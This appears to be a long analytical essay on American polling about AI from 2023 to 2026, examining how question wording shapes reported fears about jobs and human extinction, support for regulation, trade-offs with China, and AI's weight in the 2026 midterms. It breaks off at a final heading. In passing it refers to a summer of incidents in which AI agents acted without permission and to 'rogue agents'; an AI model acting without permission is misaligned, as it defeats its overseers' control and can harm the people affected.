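In the poll, 84% of voters called AI a threat to American workers and 62% worried that it could endanger humanity's future. Those voters may have had these worries already, or they may have formed an opinion only when Ipsos asked, since someone who has never thought about losing control of AI can still pick an answer from a list. Sorting Trump's supporters by how much they worry about AI would be useful only if they had those worries before the poll.

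One view is that the fears are settled and growing. Majorities in both parties have reported them to several pollsters since 2023. In September, eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In early October, more Americans felt anxious than hopeful about AI (Navigator Research, *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

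Pollsters may also partly create the fears by asking about them. Respondents risk nothing by saying they are worried, and the share of Americans who seem to fear for humanity's survival can be a third or nearly three-quarters, depending on the question.

### Three years of Reuters/Ipsos questions

The series starts in May 2023, when 61% of adults said AI could threaten civilization, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). Ipsos had given respondents a statement to agree or disagree with, and nearly three times as many agreed as disagreed, Business Insider reported. (Its story says that these people believe AI "poses an existential threat", which is a good deal stronger than "could threaten".)

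Ipsos surveyed 4,446 adults on the subject again in August 2025 and published the results in *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). In June 2026 it asked 4,531 adults about jobs in two ways and published the exact wording in its topline. The October questions are known only from press accounts.

| Poll | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | adults | AI could threaten civilization | 61% agreed |
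| August 2025 | adults | "AI putting too many people out of work permanently" | 71% concerned |
| August 2025 | adults | AI having "unpredictable consequences that people will ultimately not be able to control" | 67% said it would |
| June 2026 | adults | AI "will eliminate jobs in some professions" | 75% concerned |
| June 2026 | adults | AI "will put me or someone in my household out of work" | 53% concerned |
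| October 2026 | registered voters | AI as a threat to American workers | 84% said it was |
| October 2026 | registered voters | AI getting out of control and endangering humanity's future | 62% worried |

Each row of the table reports a different question, so the table doesn't show a trend. The job figures of 71%, 53% ten months later and 84% four months after that don't show that fear fell and then rose. The 61% in 2023 and the 62% in October 2026 aren't comparable either, so they don't show that opinion held steady. The first comes from adults responding to a statement about civilization, and the second from registered voters asked whether they worried about a longer chain of events.

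The switch from adults to registered voters probably matters less than the wording. In Ipsos's August 2026 topline, 65% of adults and 63% of registered voters disapproved of Trump, and 69% of each group said the country was on the wrong track. If the gaps are similar on AI questions, switching groups might move a result by two or three points, but not by thirteen.

Ipsos has repeated a few questions closely enough to compare. In June 2026, 73% of adults were worried about the increased use of AI, up from 68% in a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, The Star reported. The code for this question in Ipsos's June topline ends in "Y23", apparently the year Ipsos wrote it, which supports the comparison. The codes for both job questions end in "Y26". Even if the 2023 poll had only 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3 points, so the rise is probably real. But five points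 in three years is slow growth for a period in which AI went from a novelty to a tool that 40% of adults say they regularly use.

Since March 2026, Ipsos has also asked whether AI's effect on society is positive or negative. The negative share rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest so far, according to *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026). The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If August's was about as large, the margin of error on the difference is close to 4 points, so the 3-point rise could be chance. Only 11% said positive, and the remaining half were unsure or didn't answer, which makes it hard to call opinion settled.

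The clearest increase is in opposition to using AI for military targeting, which rose from 49% to 57% between August 2025 and October 2026. Both figures seem to be for registered voters. OODA Loop's *Americans fear AI permanently displacing workers* gives the 2025 result for all respondents as 48% opposed, 24% in favor and 28% unsure, so the later story's 49% is probably the same result recalculated for registered voters. But the United States went to war with Iran between the two polls, so voters may have been reacting to the war as much as to AI.

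### Other people's jobs and one's own

The June poll shows how much the job figures depend on whose job the question is about, because the same 4,531 people answered both questions on the same scale in the same interview.

| Concerned that AI will… | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | All adults, "very" concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eliminate jobs in some professions | 75% | 84% | 70% | 72% | 41% |
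| put me or someone in my household out of work | 53% | 61% | 51% | 47% | 27% |

At least 22% of adults were therefore concerned about jobs in some professions but not about their own household's. These views are consistent. If AI eliminated one job in ten, it would be an economic disaster, but most households would not lose a job. Many respondents are also retired and live with nobody who works, so AI can't put anyone in their home out of a job. For these reasons, 53% is a rather high share to be concerned about their own household.

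The October question about "a threat to American workers" is broader than either of these. It doesn't specify how many workers, how soon or how badly, and voters readily called the other items on the list threats too. The 84% is good evidence that hardly anyone thinks AI is harmless to workers, but it doesn't mean that 84% expect mass unemployment.

The August 2025 result is harder to dismiss as an effect of mild wording, because the question described an extreme outcome. *Over 70% of Americans Fear AI Replacing Jobs* (Davis, 2025) reports that 71% of people Ipsos polled were concerned about too many people being put out of work permanently. Ten months later, 75% were concerned about the far weaker idea that some professions will lose jobs. If people were weighing the wording closely, the gap ought to be wider. Many of them were probably answering a simpler question, whether AI is bad for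 jobs. Their general attitude therefore seems fairly stable, but it would be a mistake to read much into words like "permanently".

In an Ipsos poll for ABC News and The Washington Post on 9–13 October, 2,545 adults were asked to rate the risk instead of their own concern. According to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 65% said there was a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs, including majorities of every party, age group and income group. The 65% includes those who said "very high", according to International Business Times' *2 in 3 Americans Disapprove of How Trump is Handling AI* (2026). Still, a high risk of losing many jobs is a stronger claim than a threat of unstated size.

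More respondents in that poll also said AI was bad for society (57%) than said it was bad for them personally (49%). Both parties showed this gap. Among Democrats, 63% said AI was bad for society and 55% said it was bad for them. Among Republicans, 51% said it was good for society and 57% said it was good for them. Far more respondents called AI extremely bad for society (17%) than extremely good (2%).

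Combining answer categories can make fears about jobs look weaker or stronger than they are. The Reuters story on the June poll says 37% of respondents "did not worry about this at all" when asked about their household. The topline shows only 15% were not at all concerned, while another 22% were "not very concerned". In January, Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026) relied on a poll of workers who earn under $50,000 a year. The majority in its title appears to be the 52% who were "fearful or unclear" about how AI could affect their jobs, but workers who are unclear about the effect don't necessarily think their jobs are threatened.

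Employment figures give little sign so far of the losses people fear. In August 2025 Lange and Alper saw few signs of mass unemployment, with the jobless rate at 4.2% that July. Employers added 172,000 jobs in May 2026 while unemployment held steady, according to a headline in Konduparty (2026). Some companies have cut jobs in connection with AI, including the software firm Intuit, which said in May that it would lay off 17% of its staff. But Intuit said it wanted to streamline operations and concentrate on priorities such as its own AI products, which isn't the same as replacing people with software. In late September, Lange wrote that AI was upending how programmers work but that its wider effect on employment remained to be seen. National totals can also keep growing while one profession shrinks. The job fears are mostly a forecast, which people may drop if it keeps failing to come true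 or hold more firmly after one bad year.

### Four ways to ask about the end of humanity

Answers vary much more on questions about humanity's survival. Four polls asked about it in the weeks around the October survey. Quinnipiac University asked adults how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and published the results on 30 September in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The news site Politico asked over 2,000 adults what chance there was of advanced AI destroying humanity, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). The ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll asked people to rate the risk of human extinction along with other risks.

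| Poll | What people rated | Broad result | Strongest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | their concern that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned | 38% very concerned |
| Politico, September | the chance that AI could destroy humanity | about two-thirds at least "moderate" | 17% "almost certain" |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | their worry that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future | 62% worried | not published |
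| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October | the risk of human extinction from AI's growth | 33% high risk | not published |

The broad results range from 33% to 73%. Most of that spread must come from differences in the questions, because public opinion didn't shift by 40 points in five weeks. The 62% result comes from registered voters and the rest from adults, but that could explain only a little of the spread.

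The biggest difference is between being concerned about something and thinking it likely. People insure their houses against fire without expecting one, because the loss would be terrible. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Lange. Someone who put it at 10% would expect humanity to survive but still have good reason to be very concerned. That person would count toward Quinnipiac's 73% but might not call the risk "high" for ABC News. The 73% and the 33% can therefore both be right, but the 73% shouldn't be reported as the share of Americans who expect a catastrophe.

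Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially" also makes it easier to express concern, because both words express only possibility. The 25% who were not so concerned or not concerned at all had to either reject even the possibility or be untroubled by it.

The results also depend on how the answers are grouped. Quinnipiac offered four levels of concern, and 49% of respondents chose one of the middle two, with 35% "somewhat" concerned and 14% "not so" concerned. A small shift in opinion is enough to move someone between these two answers, and so between being counted as concerned and unconcerned. In the Politico poll, about half of adults saw at least a moderate chance but were not almost certain. If Politico had reported only those who were almost certain, the figure would have been 17%, and Americans would have seemed calm.

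The ABC News figure might have been higher if the poll had asked about extinction alone. Respondents also rated the risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, which 73% called high, and the risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, which 62% called high. Extinction can seem remote compared with the kind of hack that had been in the news all summer.

The four polls agree more closely at the extremes. The most alarmed respondents made up 38% of Quinnipiac's poll and 33% of ABC News's. Those who largely dismissed the danger made up 25% of Quinnipiac's poll and 22% of Politico's, where they said the chance was very small or zero. A reasonable estimate is that about a third of Americans are seriously afraid of AI ending humanity and about a quarter largely dismiss the danger. The remaining four in ten have some unease, and which side they appear on depends on how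 the question is worded. The 62% in the October poll probably includes many of them.

### People or machines?

Fears for humanity's survival can also be about people misusing AI rather than losing control of it. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Another 12% had no opinion, and 2% volunteered that neither would happen.

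Someone who fears that terrorists will use a chatbot to design a virus could be among the 73% in Quinnipiac's poll who were concerned about human survival, and still trust AI to do as it is told, since the danger in that scenario comes from the AI obeying. The October Reuters/Ipsos question referred to AI getting out of control, so it should have left out some people with this fear. That may be one reason its result was 11 points lower than Quinnipiac's.

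Even after a summer in which the most prominent incidents involved AI agents acting without permission, 52% of Americans saw other people as the greater danger, while 33% chose rogue agents. Quinnipiac made people choose between the two, so the share who fear rogue agents could be higher than 33%. Someone who is terrified of both, but slightly more of humans, counts only toward the 52%.

### Agreement bias

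Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them, perhaps out of politeness or to finish the survey faster. This agreement bias inflates the result of any question that presents one alarming statement and asks whether people agree. The 61% figure from May 2023 came from such a question. A fairer test is to ask people which of two opposite statements is closer to their view, or to give half the sample a positive version of the statement.

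A survey described in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) shows what the bias might look like. Asked about AI in science and technology, 69.5% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that it would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones, so at least 21% must have agreed with both. Some of them may agree with any statement, but both of these can be true, and plenty of people expect both harm and benefit from AI. In a September poll described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans were optimistic about AI's scientific advances and concerned about jobs.

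Other results suggest that agreement bias is modest. In the Wisconsin survey, only 39.7% agreed that AI would let people control nature in ways they shouldn't, so respondents were willing to reject an ominous statement. The June Reuters/Ipsos poll tested a positive statement, that rapid growth in the use of AI is "mainly a good thing for the country". Only 36% said it described their views and 61% said it did not, whereas most would have said it did if people simply went along with statements. Agreement bias would have raised that 36%, so people's real opinion of AI's growth may be a little worse than the poll suggests.

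The bias can't explain another result, from August 2025, in which some people agreed with one negative statement about AI but not a stronger one. Futurism reported that 67% said AI would have consequences beyond human control, while 47% said it was bad for humanity. So at least 20% expected consequences that people couldn't control but didn't say AI was bad for humanity. They may have been thinking of something like the internet, which nobody planned or controls but most people would keep. Someone who answered "worried" to the October question could have had a similarly mild outcome in mind.

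### What a wording experiment would need

The best way to measure these effects is a split-sample experiment, which randomly splits the sample in half and gives each half a different wording. The same method could isolate the effect of Trump's name. Searches found no split-sample experiment on fears about AI from 2025 or 2026.

The two June questions about jobs are the closest substitute for a wording experiment, and their results differed by 22 points. They are weaker evidence than an experiment because everyone saw both questions, so people may have answered one with the other in mind, and because the questions differ in substance as well as wording. They show that the public fears more for other people's jobs than for its own, but not how much of the 75% depends on phrasing.

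A proper test would be easy to run, because Ipsos (2026) already splits its sample for ABC News and The Washington Post into halves of about 1,270 adults. In October it asked the two halves about different subjects. If it instead asked one half how concerned they were about AI ending humanity and the other half how likely they thought that was, it could detect a difference of about 4 points. The gap between Quinnipiac's and ABC News's results suggests the actual difference would be several times larger.

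### Have the fears grown, or changed hands?

Quinnipiac has asked repeatedly whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. In March 2026, 55% said more harm, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September it was 53%. Pessimism grew a lot in that first year, and then the attack on Hugging Face, the pauses at OpenAI and the warnings from AI companies' own leaders added nothing to it. That counts against the idea that the fears are a reaction to the latest headlines, since 69% of Americans told Ipsos in September that they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown. (Rogue agents also have little to do with most people's day-to-day lives, so a question about human survival might have shown a jump.)

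In another long-running survey, the share of Americans who are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, and half are worried, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). Among people who use AI every day, 48% are worried, almost the same as among everyone else, which suggests that the fear doesn't come mostly from unfamiliarity.

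But Rutgers also found that Republicans had become more confident than Democrats that AI would act in the public interest. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were, while the national figure had hardly changed from 46%.

The polls on humanity's future show a similar reversal. In May 2023, 70% of people who had voted for Trump in 2020 thought AI could threaten civilization, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's voters. In September 2026, Politico found that 60% of Trump's 2024 voters and 70% of Kamala Harris's saw at least a moderate chance of AI destroying humanity. The exact swap in percentages is partly coincidence, because the questions were different and some people changed sides between the two elections. The reversal still fits the Rutgers result closely.

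A national total can therefore stay level while many of the people behind it change their minds. Such changes count against the fears being settled, because a deep conviction about human extinction shouldn't depend much on which party is friendlier with the AI industry. About six in ten Americans have said they see some such danger, under two presidents and in answer to quite different questions, so the total itself looks solid. It is much less certain how strongly any one of them believes it, and a voter whose fear follows the party could lose it again when the party's position changes.

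## Which rules voters want and what they would give up

Demand for regulation has changed less than the way people's fears divide by party. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed mostly the same adults twice in 2026. In February and March, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and in June and July, 68% did. The share rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans. These changes are small enough that they could be due to chance. Only 8% in each survey said the government had done too much.

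In May, before the attack on Hugging Face, most voters also wanted the government to act soon. Fox News (2026) reports that 40% of 1,002 registered voters called it extremely urgent for the government to address AI regulation, and 37% called it very urgent. Voters under 30 were less likely to call it urgent (69%) than those 65 and over (84%), although younger adults view AI more negatively. In October, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those 40 and older, ABC News reported. Some young people may dislike AI but doubt that the government can do much about it.

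The answer "too little" doesn't show what kind of rule people have in mind. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) lists public expectations of AI in 13 areas, and expectations were worst for personal privacy, children's safety online, and jobs. Many of the 68% may therefore have been thinking of stolen data or of what chatbots tell children. A law requiring developers to test their most powerful models would do little about either problem.

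The size of the majority also depends on how easily people can say they don't know. The Center Square, a news service, reported a June poll in which only 45% of registered voters said there was too little regulation of AI, 23 points below Annenberg's summer figure. In the June poll, 13% said there was too much and 23% said the amount was about right, which leaves 19% who gave none of these answers. In Annenberg's survey, that group was about 1%. Among people who gave an opinion, 56% said "too little" in the June poll and 69% in Annenberg's. So the undecided account for nearly half of the gap, and the rest probably comes from differences in wording and in who took part.

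### Support for named rules

Support for regulation does not fall sharply when pollsters name a specific rule, and for some rules it is higher than for regulation in general. The polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 adults about three rules in June 2026 (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026). The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for such rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters that month (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). The Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* includes another of the institute's polls.

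| Rule | Pollster | Support |
|---|---|---|
| companies must publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems | Verasight | 89% |
| independent reviewers must examine those systems before release | Verasight | 89% |
| the most powerful systems must have a guaranteed off switch | AI Policy Institute | 86% |
| the federal government may block a risky AI system | Verasight | 80% |
| the government must formally review the most advanced models before wide release | AI Policy Institute, in the Miami Herald | 68% |

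The 80% is the most striking number in the table, because no federal agency has this power and even the stricter bills in Congress attach conditions to it. But the question describes the system as risky, which makes blocking it hard to oppose. In practice, officials and the developer would argue about whether the system was risky, and voters might side with either.

At least 9% of Verasight's respondents wanted independent review but not a federal power to block. They seem to prefer an outside check to a government one, which may partly explain why the AI Policy Institute found 68% support for a government review and Verasight found 89% for an independent one. The answer options probably contributed too. Verasight's four published answers on test results, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", add up to 100%, so anyone with a vague preference had to take a side.

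Democrats and Republicans differ less over a specific rule than over Trump. In the institute's poll, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported the formal review. Similar shares, 80% and 61%, wanted stricter regulation in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, which suggests that many Republicans who wanted stricter rules would accept a fairly demanding one.

An advocacy group has an interest in reporting high support, but other polls found the same tendency. Gallup found majorities for government regulation and for testing by independent experts. According to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*, voters in political battlegrounds overwhelmingly favored a new federal agency for AI and a government-designed safety test. The White House has advised Congress against creating such an agency.

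### Slowing down without stopping

Slowing AI development has less support than testing. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% of adults said slowing it would be good and 13% said it would be bad, according to International Business Times. The remaining third were unsure or didn't answer. CBS News said its own September poll showed that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

Ipsos also asked whether it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly or to keep the United States ahead of other countries, and 73% chose safety. At least 18% of adults therefore put safety first without saying that a slowdown would be good. They might prefer better testing at the current speed or not know what a slowdown would involve.

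Support rises when the question gives a reason. In August, 72% of Americans backed pausing or slowing development so that each new model could be evaluated more carefully, according to Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026). Half of those supporters backed it strongly and half only somewhat. Support was 78% among the people who used AI most often, even though they had the most to lose from a delay. But the question combined pausing and slowing, so someone who wanted slightly longer tests gave the same answer as someone who wanted all training to stop.

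The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked about regulation and a pause separately. Nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved it safe. The second result may conflict less with CBS News' summary than it seems to, because "until safety is proven" makes a pause sound temporary. A respondent may have pictured a few months of extra tests, but nobody has a way to prove that an advanced model is safe, so the literal meaning was closer to an indefinite ban.

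### Data centers

Limits on data centers were one of the less popular measures in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, with support from 56% of registered voters. But opinion on data centers has moved much faster than opinion on AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% between the spring and summer surveys. Meanwhile, New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centers.

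A change in who answered probably doesn't explain the increase, because opposition rose by about the same amount among the 1,241 people who took part in both surveys. Strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%, while the share who were "somewhat" opposed fell slightly, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's topline. Among Republicans, total opposition rose from 39% to 54%. ABC News reported that by October, about two-thirds of adults opposed new data centers anywhere in the country, and even more opposed them in their own communities.

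Opposition to local data centers has little to do with fear of AI. Heavy AI users were much less likely than non-users to expect AI to harm the country (29% against 54%), but they opposed local data centers almost as often (60% against 64%). A data center affects its neighbors whatever they think of AI. In the spring, 38% of adults expected AI to have a bad effect on household utility costs and 14% expected a good one.

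People who oppose a nearby data center also give up little by doing so. If a county turns one down, its residents can still use AI that runs elsewhere, though they may lose some jobs and tax revenue. A national limit, by contrast, would leave developers with less computing power, and customers might pay more. Local opposition is therefore a poor guide to how much people would give up to restrain AI as a whole.

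### Washington or the states

When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in the spring who should take the lead on regulating AI, 52% of adults said the federal government, 15% said state governments and 33% weren't sure. Just under half of Republicans chose the federal government, and 15% chose the states, the same share as among Democrats.

This result is weaker support for preemption than it seems, because a person can want Washington to lead and still want states to add their own rules, as they do on pollution. In the May Fox News poll, which let voters assign responsibility to several parties at once, 39% said state governments should have a great deal of it, compared with 51% for the federal government and 54% for the technology industry. The states' share was more than twice as high as when people had to pick only one level of government.

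The industry's 54% gives the administration some support for relying on companies. But in September, 73% of adults worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. Voters seem to think that companies should take responsibility and haven't done so. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that an earlier Fox News poll also found little agreement on who should regulate AI.

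### AI and military targets

Opposition to using AI to choose military targets rose from 49% in August 2025 to 57% in October 2026, according to the press account of the Reuters/Ipsos polls. The news site Our Today reported that 48% of all adults in the 2025 poll thought the government should "never" pick strike targets with AI. The overall figure would be 48% if 49% of registered voters and 45% of the remaining quarter of adults held this view, so it matters little whether the 2025 figure covers registered voters or all adults.

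The word "never" matters more. The October question is known only from a paraphrase, which describes people as opposed to the government using AI in this way. Someone who would allow it in an emergency could count as opposed in October but would not have said "never" the year before. If Ipsos softened the wording, that may explain part of the rise. The result also doesn't cover every military use of AI. A voter who objects to AI choosing a target might accept an officer choosing one from a model's list of possible targets.

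The United States was fighting an unpopular war with Iran when Ipsos asked the question again. Quinnipiac University Poll's *6 in 10 Voters Oppose U.S. Military Action in Iran* (2026) found that 60% of voters opposed the military action in July and 34% supported it. Ipsos' *Americans continue to expect extended U.S. military involvement in Iran* (2026) found that 83% of Americans expected a long involvement by late August, up from 60% in early March. The war may have caused the rise on Ipsos' earlier question, since people who oppose a war may well oppose any new way of choosing targets in it, but the summer's rogue agents could have had the same effect. Separate results for the war's supporters and opponents would help, but Reuters' published figures don't include them.

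### Rating aims and choosing between them

On 8 October, the day after Reuters published its poll, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research released a survey about what the government should try to achieve. It interviewed 2,140 adults online and by telephone from 24 to 28 September, finishing the day before Trump announced the companies' safety accord. The respondents came from AmeriSpeak, a probability-based panel like Ipsos's. Labow gives the margin of error as 2.9 points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 2.1 points, so the weighted survey is only about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,100 to 1,200 people.

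In that survey, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% said too slowly. AP-NORC then asked how important various aims should be for the government, and Ortutay and Sanders report the shares who answered "extremely" or "very" important:

- About 8 in 10 said this of keeping AI under human control, and about as many of protecting workers.
- Most said it of limiting environmental harm and of economic growth.
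- About half said it of promoting innovation.
- Slightly fewer than half said it of competing with countries such as China.

Democrats and Republicans gave similar ratings to human control, workers and innovation. Republicans cared more about growth and foreign competition, while Democrats cared more about the environment.

People rated each aim separately, so they could call all of them very important, and many did. If 80% rated human control highly and 50% rated innovation highly, at least 30% rated both highly. A politician could therefore truthfully cite the ratings in support of every aim. The ratings show what people care about, but not what they would want if a safety rule held back a useful product.

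The September Reuters/Ipsos poll made people choose between safe development and the country's lead in AI, and 73% put safe development first while only 23% put the lead first. That 23% is about half the share who rated competition with China highly in AP-NORC's survey. The Pew Research Center (2026) similarly found that 43% called US leadership in AI extremely or very important (54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats). Together, these polls suggest that many Americans want the country to lead in AI but would put safety first if they had to choose.

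Forced-choice questions also exaggerate opinion, because they count a slight preference the same as a strong one and make people choose between two aims they may think the country can achieve together. The phrase "safely and responsibly" is so appealing that it makes choosing the other option feel reckless. A company could develop AI safely under strict federal law or under its own rules, so the 73% includes some people who don't want much regulation.

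### Do voters count the cost?

Most questions about specific rules didn't include any drawbacks. People who hear about independent testing but not about delays or higher prices have little reason to say no, so a skeptic can fairly discount an 89% obtained this way. The administration's main warning is that strict rules would let China catch up, so the most useful polls include that warning in the question.

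*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports on one such survey by the polling firm Change Research, with 2,702 registered voters. A majority preferred stricter regulation even when the question said the United States might lose its lead as a result. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters which was the bigger risk, light regulation or strict rules that might let a country like China become the world leader. A plurality of 43% said light regulation, and 33% said strict rules. In these two polls and three others, the answer depends heavily on the trade-off that people see.

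| Poll | Cautious option | Other option | Cautious | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | develop AI carefully | advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | about 80% | about 20% |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | light regulation is the bigger risk | strict rules that might let China lead are the bigger risk | 43% | 33% |
| Change Research, April 2026 | stricter regulation, even if China might lead | – | a majority | – |
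| Fox News, May 2026 | protect the public interest | promote innovation | 80% | 19% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | develop AI safely and responsibly | keep the US ahead | 73% | 23% |

The cautious side is ahead in every poll that published both shares. The Napolitan result is the closest, but its 10-point gap is still about twice the margin of error on the difference. Excluding the 23% of its respondents who weren't sure, the cautious side has 57%, a majority but well short of 80%. Only the Napolitan and Change Research questions linked regulation to the loss of the lead. The Fox News poll asked about "careful" development, which respondents could have interpreted in many ways.

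The skeptic is partly right, because stating the cost seems to reduce support and make more people unsure, but it doesn't reverse the result. Republicans were cautious too. In the Napolitan poll, 48% of them called light regulation the bigger risk, compared with 42% of Democrats, a difference that could easily be chance in a sample of this size.

Losing the lead to China would be a small sacrifice for some groups, because they care little about keeping it. Only 36% of women told Pew that US leadership in AI was highly important, compared with 50% of men. But the oldest voters are both the most attached to American leadership and among the keenest on caution. People aged 65 and over were more than twice as likely as those under 30 to say that leadership mattered, and in the Fox News poll they were also the most likely to put the public interest ahead of innovation (88%, against 66% of voters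 under 30).

None of these polls asked about drawbacks that people would notice at home. OpenAI expected its new monitoring to need about 20% more computing power, which customers might have to pay for. Slower development could also delay things people want. Medical research was the only one of the 13 areas in the Annenberg surveys where more adults expected good effects than bad ones, by 57% to 16%. Voters who would give up a lead over China might still object to a two-year delay in a cancer treatment.

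Pollsters could measure how much voters would give up for AI rules by asking random groups of respondents about different trade-offs, such as paying $2, $5 or $20 more a month for a subscription, or accepting a delay of six months or two years. The point at which support falls below half would show how much the rules are worth to people. A single question about China can't show this, because respondents might take "falling behind" to mean a few weeks or a permanent loss.

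What Americans would give up in a slowdown also depends on whether China slows down, and they are divided on whether to work with other countries. In the May Fox News poll, 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favored coordination, while six in ten Republicans, who care more about staying ahead of China, preferred to act alone.

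## Did AI risk move votes in the 2026 midterms?

Voters who would give up a lead over China for the sake of safety may still vote for their usual party. Pollsters measure opinion on an issue separately from its salience, which is how much it matters to people compared with other issues. Someone can tell Ipsos that Washington takes AI too lightly and still choose a senator because of grocery prices.

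AI could change a person's vote only if it outweighed their reasons for voting the other way and they saw a difference between the candidates. Newsweek rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster) in five areas. The parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, national security, and jobs and the economy, and differed clearly only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Voters who feared losing control of AI therefore had little reason to prefer either party, although those who hated data centers had an obvious choice.

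### Where AI ranked

In August, Ipsos asked 1,215 adults to choose the most important problem facing the country. A single option covering the economy, unemployment and jobs came first with 22%. Threats to democracy had 13% and corruption 11%. AI wasn't among the 14 problems listed.

The economy was still the top issue in October, according to Pew Research Center results reported in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026). It was also the top issue on election day in the AP Voter Poll, which surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states. About 4 in 10 named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, which leaves roughly 3 in 10 for everything else (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026).

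Polls that did offer AI as an answer better support the skeptical view. In an AP-NORC survey, the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Only 3% of voters in an October NBC News poll named AI data centers as the country's most important issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked people what had driven their vote. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, said in a webinar that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent", according to Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026).

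Pollsters also seem to have treated AI as a minor election issue. The Economist/YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,440 registered voters on 23–26 October. Judging by the question titles, none of the first 44 questions was specifically about AI, and three were about a single campaign ad.

### What a fixed list can hide

People voting partly about AI would not show up as AI voters if they chose a related issue from the Ipsos list. A person who expects AI to take her job would probably have chosen "economy, unemployment, and jobs". Someone angry about a data center's noise and water use might have chosen the environment, and someone who thinks technology companies have bought the government might have chosen corruption.

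Respondents could also choose "Other", and 7% did. More than 7% might have chosen AI if it had been listed, because people usually settle for an answer on the list instead of thinking of their own. Listing a subject can also inflate its share by reminding people of something they had forgotten. But the NBC and Cygnal results suggest that AI wouldn't have ranked near the top even if Ipsos had listed it.

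A more serious argument is that some voters who chose the economy may have had AI in mind. Reason, a libertarian magazine that supports data centers, points out that people dislike them mainly because they might raise electricity prices, and that cost of living was the top concern in the same NBC poll. This is plausible, but the same argument could be made about any other expense, such as health insurance or fuel. A pollster would have to ask those voters which costs they had in mind and whether they blamed AI for their bills.

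A small group can also decide a close election if it cares enough about an issue. Suppose the 3% who put data centers first would otherwise have split evenly between the parties, but the issue led them to vote 80–20 for Democrats. That 60-point shift among 3% of voters would move the overall margin by 1.8 points, enough to flip a race with a one-point margin. With Cygnal's figure of 1%, the overall margin would move by 0.6 points. The 80–20 split is hypothetical, and if most of these voters were already Democrats, the issue may have moved hardly any votes.

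Four days before the election, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026), an article on the business site Tech.co, suggested that fear of superintelligence could affect the result. It based this on a survey of 1,000 registered voters by Bryson Gillette, a public affairs and communications firm, in which 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

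Bryson Gillette conducted the survey at the end of September, around the time Ipsos was starting its own for Reuters, and Tech.co published the results on 30 October. The 61% is close to the 62% of voters in the Reuters/Ipsos poll who worried about loss of control, so the two surveys support each other on what voters thought, but they don't show how much the issue mattered to them. A voter can oppose superintelligence and never think about it in the voting booth, especially if neither candidate has mentioned it.

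### The money

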